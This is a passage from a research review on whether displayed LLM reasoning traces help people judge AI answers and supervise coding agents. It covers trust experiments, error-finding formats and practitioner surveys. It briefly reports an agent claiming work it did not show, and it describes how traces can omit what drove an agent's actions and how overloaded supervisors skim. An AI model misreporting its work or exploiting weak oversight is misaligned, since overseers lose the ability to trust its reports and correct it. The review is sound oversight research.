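Those law-school results combine people's own ability with their use of the AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also from May 2026, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tried to isolate the effect of the explanation by using questions that participants would struggle to answer themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the questions were maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person was shown eight AI answers, four of them right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each one they accurately judged as correct or incorrect.

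One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, DeepSeek-R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, and arguments both for and against the answer. The last two columns below give sensitivity and bias, calculated from the published rates using signal detection theory.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ | Bias, c |
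|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and co-authors conclude that only showing people arguments for and against an answer improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers, and no more wrong ones, than people who saw neither a trace nor arguments. They told right from wrong answers as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, though they were also more inclined to accept answers.

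The paper's measure of false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 41.9% for those who saw the full trace, and 40.9% for those who saw arguments for and against. Showing arguments for and against still looks better where accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake, because people accepted fewer wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

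More worryingly, when people said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, compared with 36% when the trace had not helped. Only half of all the answers were correct. People's judgements were also less accurate when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they did not (67%). They seem to have treated a trace they could follow as a sign that the answer was right, much as other people have treated a long explanation or a passed check.

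### Formats that helped readers find errors

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) compared six ways of presenting reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format, kept only the problems it got right in all six, and planted one error in some solutions. Fifty people then looked for errors.

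| Format | Preferred overall | Saw an error in a correct solution | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority choice among several step-by-step solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

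Plain steps did best on both measures of accuracy, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. A plan may make reasoning look well organised while giving the reader more text to search. A sound outline can also distract from a faulty calculation.

These percentages come from small samples. Each person looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, so each format received at most 50 judgements, and the differences in false alarm rates amount to a few answers. People could also have spotted an error by comparing versions, which a user with a single trace can't do.

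Interactive formats may help more. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025), 125 people looked for errors in solutions to maths problems. They detected 73.5% with a standard trace, 80.6% with an interactive version of the steps, 82.5% with the reasoning written as a program, and 85.6% with an interactive graph. The graph might have helped by showing how the steps connect, which could spare readers from holding earlier results in working memory.

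*LLM4Trust* (2026) also found a benefit in a smaller study. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust something, and a language model's explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. As with the vehicle displays, though, accuracy may have improved only because people agreed more often with advice that was usually right.

Displayed reasoning seems most useful when readers can check each step against something they know or can see, such as a sum or a fact in the question. It helped the hiring managers least, who needed to notice what the AI's reasoning had left out. The law-school questions may fall in between, since a reader can understand every step of an argument and still misjudge whether the conclusion follows.

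### What programmers read

Participants in these experiments could concentrate on the reasoning. The hiring experiment displayed it word by word to make sure people read it. Programmers who use AI agents have less reason to read so carefully, because they delegate work partly to free their attention for something else.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 74% said they reviewed an AI agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they checked its reasoning trace, logs or record of actions. Of the 107 who answered later questions about permissions and supervision, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information.

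These figures are compatible, since someone who usually reads traces may skip them on a busy day. But the 67% covers three different things, so the survey doesn't show how many people read the reasoning trace itself. The surrounding software logs the commands an agent ran, whereas the model writes the reasoning trace and can leave out what drove those commands.

The interviews support showing people what an agent is doing. One programmer checked which tools and scripts the agent used, and another stepped in when it claimed to have done something but did not display the changes. A third saw only the final result and found it hard to understand what the agent had done. In the survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, which would be hard to do without seeing some of the work in progress.

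Following everything an agent does can cancel out the benefit of having one. One interviewee said that it turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another said that with a three-hour deadline they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. In the survey, 70% watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 32% watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable. This roughly matches Moray and Inagaki's rule for when to look, provided that people judge the risk correctly. They may not always do so, since participants missed silent defects in a coding agent's work.

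Most practitioners (73%) claimed to fully understand their agents. In the interviews, though, people often meant only that they understood what they could see. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me and only observable things". Someone who judges an agent this way relies on cues and may have no explicit model of how it decides what to do. The interviews and the survey both rely on self-reports, and the volunteers may have had stronger views about agents than most programmers do.

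When the researchers asked what people wanted, 58% chose a lasting record of the agent's activity and 46% a clearer view of what it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed where the agent had been. These requests are mostly about what the agent did, which a user can check without knowing why.

### Arguments about what to show

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that agents overload the people who supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goal while approving actions, following a changing plan and remembering what the agent has done. Meanwhile, the agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can review them. Tired users approve actions without much thought. If developers use those approvals to train the next system, they may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries that make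 careful supervision even less likely.

Mitchell and her co-authors also claim that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires. The practitioners' accounts of fatigue and skipped reasoning support the first part of the argument, about overload. The claim of lasting decline has weaker support. It relies partly on users' own reports and on early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections in brain activity. That evidence doesn't show that months of supervising agents make people worse at it. The proposed training loop is a plausible risk, but nobody has demonstrated it yet.

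Mitchell and her co-authors partly agree that clearer traces and better logs would solve the problem, but they argue that explanations use up the same limited attention, can be wrong, and can make people more likely to accept the system's answer. They suggest grouping related actions so that users can review them together, automatically checking whatever needs no human judgement, and planting known errors to test whether supervisors are still paying attention.

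In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They accept that writing out steps can make a model more accurate, but they worry that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage readers to attribute a mind to the system. Readers who also believe that the system knows more than they do may then defer to it on matters well beyond its demonstrated abilities.

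This argument is conceptual, and the trace experiments support only part of it. Seeing the reasoning raised people's trust or agreement, but the experiments did not show that people attributed more of a mind to the system, or that this was why they agreed. Hiding the reasoning would also remove the steps that helped people locate errors in the studies by Lim and colleagues and by Nguyen. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the answer were the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones.

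A less drastic remedy, favoured by Mitchell and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues, is to have users commit to their own answer before they see the model's. The hiring experiment suggests that this won't be enough alone. Every participant decided first, yet those who then read the AI's reasoning still deferred to the AI more often. The experiment had no group that skipped the first decision, so we can't tell how much worse participants would have done without it.
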